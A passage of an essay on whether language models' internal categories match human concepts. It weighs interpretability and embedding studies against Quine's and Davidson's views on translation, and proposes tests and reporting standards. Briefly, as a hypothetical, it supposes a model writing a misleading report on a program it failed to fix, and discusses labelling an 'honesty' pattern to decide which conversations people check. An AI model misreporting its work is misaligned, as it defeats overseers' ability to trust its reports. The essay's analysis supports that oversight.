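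The study is narrower than its conclusion about a universal "language of thought" suggests. In the full paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues say that they studied the model through a simplified replacement and that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the successes as "existence proofs". "Small" is also a favourable case, because Wierzbicka and Goddard include it, along with "big", among the meanings they believe every language can express.

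### Two readings of the evidence

One reading is that these models separate content from language, a separation Quine called a fiction. The patching experiments are the best evidence for this reading, because they change one without changing the other. Another reading is that the researchers tested words from the shared fund, where even Quine thought it harmless to assume fixed content, and that elsewhere the models fit smaller languages to the categories of the largest one.

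The second reading is right about the words, since books, lemons, flowers and smallness are very different from spirits and forces. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that they used only very simple concepts, and they mention the German word *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature, as one they did not test. Wu and colleagues' translated sentences covered a wider range of subjects, but professional translators had already decided that they matched, and each sentence only had to be closer to its translation than a random sentence was. "A spirit is visiting her" would pass as a translation of "She has a fever" if the random sentence were about steel exports.

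The claim that everything is fitted to English has less support. It describes Llama-2 fairly well, but Baichuan-2 leans towards Chinese, and the model trained without English still had a shared space. It is more defensible to claim that a model fits its languages to one another, and that the language with the most training data has the most influence. A multilingual model resembles the Belgian bilinguals who named household objects, so its shared content may come partly from learning the languages together. The word vectors learned separately for each language are more like two monolinguals, and they matched less well.

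### An experiment that would separate them

The two readings make different predictions about words that lack an equivalent, such as the French *doux* that Kuhn discussed. Researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Train three models on the same amount of French. The first gets nothing else, the second also gets a great deal of English, and the third a great deal of Chinese.
2. Ask each model in French whether *doux* applies to a range of new cases, and check the answers against those of French speakers.
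3. In the second model, patch the vector for *doux* into an English prompt in place of "soft", and ask about the same cases in English.
4. Repeat all this with a word like *livre* (book), for which both readings predict success.

If content separates from language, the three models should agree about *doux*, and the patched vector should carry the word's whole French range of meaning, so that the model also accepts it for underseasoned soup and a gentle slope in English. If models fit French to their dominant language, the second model's French answers should drift towards "soft" or "sweet" and the third's towards some Chinese category. All three models might instead use *doux* correctly in French while the patched vector fails in English, which neither reading allows for. That result would resemble Kuhn's view of the interpreter, who learns a foreign term without acquiring a translation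 of it.

French and English have influenced each other for centuries, so researchers should then try a language more like Kalaba. Most such languages have little written text, and a model might handle their words badly for that reason alone. Researchers could cut the French text to the same size and repeat the experiment to see how much of any failure came from the lack of text.

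## Judging whether a model's categories match human concepts

To patch the vector for *doux*, a researcher must first decide which pattern of activity in the network stands for *doux*. Researchers make the same kind of decision when they label a pattern "dog" or "honesty". They observe when the pattern occurs and look for an English word that fits the same occasions, much as Quine's linguist wrote "Rabbit" beside "Gavagai". The label is a translation and can be wrong in the same ways as other translations.

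A researcher can test a label by asking four questions:

1. Does the system apply its category to the same cases as people apply the word?
2. Does it treat the same things as similar?
3. Does it connect the category with the same conclusions?
4. Does the category have the same effects on behaviour?

To ask any of these questions, she needs pictures, words or sentences that both people and the system can respond to. The fixed-content assumption tends to come in here, because someone has to decide that each item means the same to people and to the system.

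### The same cases

The simplest test is to show a system pictures and count how often it names them as people do. In 2016, Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a faulty program to tell wolves from huskies, to see whether people would notice the fault. All the wolves in the training pictures stood in snow, and the program learned to respond to the snow. It would do well on new pictures of the same sort, and only a wolf on grass or a husky in snow would reveal the fault.

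Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, argues that this program faced the inscrutability of reference, since "wolf" could have meant the animal or the snow. The comparison is loose, because a picture of a wolf on grass would settle that question, whereas no picture could settle whether *gavagai* is true of rabbits or rabbit stages. The program only lacked evidence, but a tester can supply the missing picture only if she thinks of it. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, mention a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian crossing the road away from a crosswalk, and they blame the system's failure to understand that people cross in such places. A test set of pedestrians on crosswalks would not have revealed this failure.

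Testers can look for such faults more systematically by changing one feature at a time. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, invented 18 classes of images, with names like "dax" and "blick". Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and either a clean or a fuzzy edge. They made sets of images that were identical except for one of these features, so a system could not rely on something irrelevant, such as the size of the shapes. The image models they tested did very well.

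People did worse, mainly because they had trouble seeing the fuzzy edges. When 150 people classified new images after seeing three examples of each class, the majority answer was right 63% of the time. Lovering and Pavlick point out that someone who mistakes a cat for a skunk may still have the concept of a cat. So when a model and a person disagree about a case, the researcher has to decide whether they have different concepts or one of them has made a mistake, as Davidson's interpreter did with the yawl.

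In all these tests, people choose the categories first, and the system can only pick from their list. If a system grouped wolves with snow-covered fences, the tests could not reveal this and would count every answer as a right or wrong use of a human category.

### The same similarities

Researchers can also derive the categories from the model. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, used 1,049 items in 34 categories from three psychological studies of the 1970s. Participants in those studies had rated how typical each item was of its category, rating a robin, for instance, as a more typical bird than a penguin. For each of more than 40 models, Shani and colleagues used a program to sort the items' vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories. They scored how well the clusters matched the categories, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect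 match.

The models averaged about 0.45 with their initial vectors and about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, a small, older model designed to represent text rather than generate it, scored 0.60, which matched or exceeded the scores of models 100 times its size.

The models did much worse on typicality. If a model's categories are organized like people's, the vector for "robin" should be closer to the vector for "bird" than the vector for "penguin" is. The correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most of the models that generate text. The correlation was generally even weaker at the layers that separated the categories best.

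Shani and colleagues also argue that models organize concepts more efficiently than people do, at the expense of detail. They score a set of categories by adding two quantities:

*score* = *information* + *spread*

The information is how much an item's category narrows down which item it is. For eight items, it is 1 bit with two equal categories and 2 bits with four. The spread is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its category. Larger categories reduce the information but usually increase the spread. A lower total of the two means the categories are more efficient, and the models' clusters always scored lower than the human categories.

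This comparison favours the models because it measures distances between their own vectors, and the clustering program looks for groups that keep those distances small. People did not form categories such as furniture with that aim. If researchers measured distances by human judgements of similarity instead, the human categories might do better.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, found a much closer match using vectors obtained in another way. They gave Llama-3 descriptions paired with the words they describe, then a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and took the vector from which the model was about to produce "moon". The model gave the expected word 79.5% of the time with one example pair and 89.5% of the time with 24. The table compares these vectors with two older kinds, one with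 a single vector for each word and one with a vector for each dictionary sense.

| Human judgement | Llama-3 | One vector per word | One vector per sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| How similar two words are (correlation) | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Which of three pictured objects is the odd one out | 52.4% | 43.5% | 49.7% |
| Which broad category a thing belongs to | 90.6% | 77.9% | 85.1% |

Guessing gives 33% on the odd-one-out task. The best possible score is about 68%, because people often disagree about which object to reject.

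The two studies used different human ratings, so they do not directly contradict each other. Both included Llama models, but they examined different representations. Shani and colleagues compared vectors for words on their own or in a standard prompt, while Xu and colleagues gave the models a full description and examples of the task. Whether a model treats robins as typical birds may therefore depend on the layer and the preceding text.

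Llama-3's errors on the odd-one-out task were most common when people had chosen by colour or texture. Xu and colleagues compare the model with people blind from birth, who learn about colours largely by inference. The high score for broad categories doesn't reflect this difference between the model and people, since nobody needs to know a lemon's colour to classify it as food. The materials may also have contributed to the difference. People saw photographs and the model got descriptions. The researchers treated the two as the same item, although a description of a lemon may leave out the colour that a photograph shows.

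### Whether models converge

Xu and colleagues also compared 67 models and found that the ones better at naming things from descriptions arranged concepts more like one another. They connect this with the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as models improve, their representations converge on a single model of the reality behind their data, whether they learn from text, images or something else.

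Huh and colleagues tested this using pictures with captions. They compared each picture's nearest neighbours in an image model with its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model, and measured how much the two sets overlapped. The overlap was larger for better language models. But the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. They also accepted that some information may exist in only one medium, since words can't fully convey the sight of a total eclipse and a picture can hardly express a belief in free speech.

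Later results are mixed. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues converted one text model's vectors into another's without using any matched sentences, which suggests that the two sets of vectors had much the same shape. In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues argued that size alone can give larger networks higher similarity scores. After the researchers corrected for this, items still had some of the same neighbours in image and language models, but the distances between items did not match.

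The number of items also matters. In a set of 1,000 pictures, the nearest neighbours of a poodle may be dogs of any breed, so two models can agree without distinguishing poodles from terriers. In a set of a million, the nearest neighbours may all be poodles, and the same models may disagree about which poodles are nearest. Agreement on the small set is therefore evidence only that both models group dogs together. Using captions also relies on the fixed-content assumption, because a person wrote each one to go with its picture. And even if all models converged on one arrangement of concepts, people might not share it.

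### The same conclusions

Someone who has the concept of a dog expects a dog to breathe and to have had a mother. According to *conceptual role semantics*, such connections make up a concept's meaning. Xu and colleagues provide some evidence about these connections. They used Llama-3's vectors to predict how people rate things on various scales, such as animals by speed or size. A cheetah, for example, might get 5 out of 5 for speed but 3 for size. The correlation between the predictions and people's ratings was above 0.5 for 48 of the 52 scales, and the median correlation across all the scales was 0.82.

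This shows that the vectors contain enough information to work out that cheetahs are fast, but not that the model does so. Xu and colleagues warn that models may not rely on these representations when they generate text. One could ask the model directly, but someone would still have to choose the questions. The scales covered only features that English speakers have words for, such as speed and size, so they couldn't reveal a connection that the model makes and people don't.

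A match can also depend on which questions the researcher chooses. Rane and colleagues describe the finding that young children think a tall, thin glass contains more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. If all the glasses in a test had the same shape, children and adults would always agree about which held more. Kuhn's two groups of physics students similarly agreed about mass until the Moon moved in an unexpected way.

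As with the fever sentence, even a complete list of a model's conclusions would not show which of them belong to the concept and which are just beliefs.

### The same effects on behaviour

A pattern may carry information that the network never uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. For a pattern to represent dogs, it must carry information about whether dogs are present, and the network must do worse at relevant tasks if someone removes that information. It must also be possible to make the network misrepresent something as a dog, for example by inserting the pattern while the network processes a sentence about a cat.

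Lovering and Pavlick tested the effect of removing a concept from their image models. They expected that removing the layout from a model's vector for an image would force the system to guess the layout but still let it identify the shape and edge. They could still detect the remaining concepts in the vector, but the system's choice of class names did not change as they had predicted. The concepts may have had a different causal role from the one they expected, but their method removed only the most obvious trace of each concept, so they leave the question open.

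In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues studied the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. They developed a tool called the *Jacobian lens*, which measures a pattern's average effect on the model's later output across many contexts (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). Dehaene and Naccache report in their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), that these concepts appear in a band of intermediate layers. Wendler and colleagues had also found the English word "flower" most clearly between a model's early and final layers.

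The Jacobian lens gives better grounds for a label than a correlation does, because it measures a pattern's effects. But it identifies concepts by the words they lead the model to produce, so it is poorly suited to finding concepts the model has no word for. Gurnee and colleagues think that most of the model's processing never becomes available for report, and a match in the reportable part is weak evidence of a match in the rest.

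An average can also hide exceptions. Suppose strengthening a pattern makes a model more likely, on average, to admit its mistakes across 1,000 test conversations, and the researchers label the pattern "honesty". The same pattern might have no effect when the model writes a report on a program it has failed to fix. The researchers also chose in advance to look for admissions of mistakes, which already assumed that the pattern's content was close to that of the English word.

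### Fluent language and shared concepts

Even a model that converses fluently in English may need such tests. Rane and colleagues argue, citing Quine's *gavagai*, that fluent language does not establish shared concepts. They also think people should align an AI system's concepts with human ones before trying to align its values, since telling a system to protect pedestrians will not help if it does not recognize them.

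Rane and colleagues' practical argument is sound, but it doesn't need Quine, whose views fit it poorly. They want to judge understanding by "a shared conceptual structure" instead of linguistic performance. Quine used *gavagai* to argue that no such structure underlies what people are disposed to say, even for two neighbours who speak English. Rane and colleagues also want talking with an AI system to be "functionally equivalent" to talking with a person, which is close to Quine's late view that fluent conversation is the test of a translation. Their argument is stronger when they say that people can assume more about one another because they have similar bodies and experiences. They add that similar representations do not guarantee that a model uses its concepts as people do.

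### New words for missing concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines each have concepts the other lacks. One of their examples is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised expert players during its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the move reflected a pattern people had not thought of. In later work on chess, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted new concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters.

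Hewitt and colleagues propose giving such concepts new words. This should also discourage researchers from assuming that a pattern they call "sentiment" is what people mean by sentiment. To teach a language model a new word, they add a vector for it and train only that vector. Each training prompt contains the word and comes with a preferred and a rejected response. They adjust the vector until the word makes the preferred kind of response more likely.

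They tried this with three words on Gemma, a model from Google:

- The first replaced "ensure" in requests for a response of a given length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. Without it, Gemma never produced the requested length in their tests, but with it, many more responses did.
- The second asked for variety. When Gemma has to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always says 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses have only about a 20% chance of including the right one. Random guessing reaches 69% after 10 guesses. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.
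- The third stood for Gemma's own standard of a good response. The researchers had Gemma score several of its responses to each request, and used the best and worst as the preferred and rejected ones. Gemma later gave an average of 3.8 out of 5 to responses it wrote when asked for "extremely good" ones in this sense, and 3.2 when asked for "extremely not good" ones.

The third word still worked after "not", though it was never used that way in training, so the model could combine it with ordinary English. But all three words express concepts people already have. People can explain the third, for example, as "what Gemma would score highly". The experiments show that people can control a model with a new word, but they don't show that people have learned a foreign concept from it.

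A follow-up later in 2025, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, comes closer to that. Hewitt and his co-authors asked models to explain their new words in ordinary English, then replaced each word with its explanation to see whether the effect was the same. Some explanations contained what they call "machine-only synonyms", which look unrelated to people but affect the model in much the same way. If having the same effects makes two expressions synonymous, these are synonyms for the model but not for us. A researcher who read only the English explanation would probably misunderstand the word.

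Other people expect such differences to disappear as models grow and learn from more data. Hewitt and colleagues reply that trivial changes to a prompt still have baffling effects on models' responses, and that systems which outperform people will differ from them even more. Their examples of superhuman play do not prove this for language models, because AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, whereas a language model first learns from human writing.

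### Charity towards a system trained on our text

Davidson would say that the grandmasters could learn AlphaZero's concepts only because they already shared its board, pieces and aim. On his view, we can interpret a system only if we find it mostly right by our own standards. This seems especially true of language models, since we accept most of the sentences they produce about rabbits.

Davidson's argument applies imperfectly to language models. His interpreter starts with the sentences that a speaker holds true, but a model that has only learned to predict text will continue a flat-earth pamphlet as readily as a geography textbook. Developers usually train a chatbot further so that it answers questions more consistently, which makes it more like a speaker. Davidson also held that a speaker's simplest sentences are about whatever causes them, such as a passing rabbit, but a model trained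 only on text learns about rabbits only from sentences.

People also talk about things they have never encountered. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, discuss an argument by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen that starts from this fact. Suppose Lucy reads on a website that the mathematician Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she knows nothing else about him. In fact, Gödel proved it. When Lucy repeats the claim, she still refers to Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen think a model's words can refer in the same way, because its training text has a history of meaningful use.

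Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a speaker must also intend to use the name as others do. As Kripke observed, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models have no such intentions, partly because a model uses the same vector for "bat" whether the word means the animal or the sports equipment. But the vector is the same only at the start, before the model's layers change it, so this doesn't show that models lack such intentions, though they may.

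Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, their argument applies to the words a model produces rather than to the patterns inside it. A model's word "wolf" could inherit its reference to wolves from human speakers even if the pattern that produces the word responds mainly to talk of snow. Davidson's argument has the same limit, because charity concerns a speaker's beliefs as a whole. We might agree with nearly everything a chatbot tells us about dogs even if no English word fits the patterns that produce its answers.

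Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept *alien* if it matters to what a network does but people could never understand it. They conjecture, without arguing for it, that research on the inner workings of models can succeed only if such concepts are few or unimportant. Nagel's example of the nine-year-olds illustrates why Davidson's argument doesn't prove it either.

### What a claim of a match should include

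Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a remark by the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". They add that someone also has to choose how to measure precision, and that the right choice depends on what the interpreter already understands and wants to do. The same is true of the claim that a model's category matches a human concept. To be defensible, it should specify four things:

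- *The cases.* These include how the researchers chose the test items and which kinds they left out.
- *The measure.* The researchers should say which of the four tests they used and where in the model they looked. They should also report how far people agree with one another, as Xu and colleagues did, since there may be no single human concept to match.
- *The grain.* Two systems may agree about dogs but not about poodles, or about which things are neighbours but not about how far apart they are.
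- *The purpose.* A match may be close enough for one use and not for another.

Suppose researchers find a pattern that is active when a model gives true answers to 500 questions about geography and inactive when it gives false ones. Removing the pattern makes false answers more common, so they label it "honesty". The label may be good enough for choosing which conversations a person should check, but it would not justify promising that the model never misleads anyone, because the test included no true but misleading answers and no sincere mistakes.

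Another researcher could label the same pattern "what most people believe", and on most of the 500 questions her label would fit as well as "honest". She could test the two labels with a popular mistake, such as the belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If the pattern is active when the model says that Sydney is the capital, her label fits better. If it is inactive, "honest" fits better, but "true" fits equally well. To choose between "honest" and "true", the researchers would need cases in which the model says something false that it has good reason to accept, and they would first have to agree on what counts as the model accepting something.
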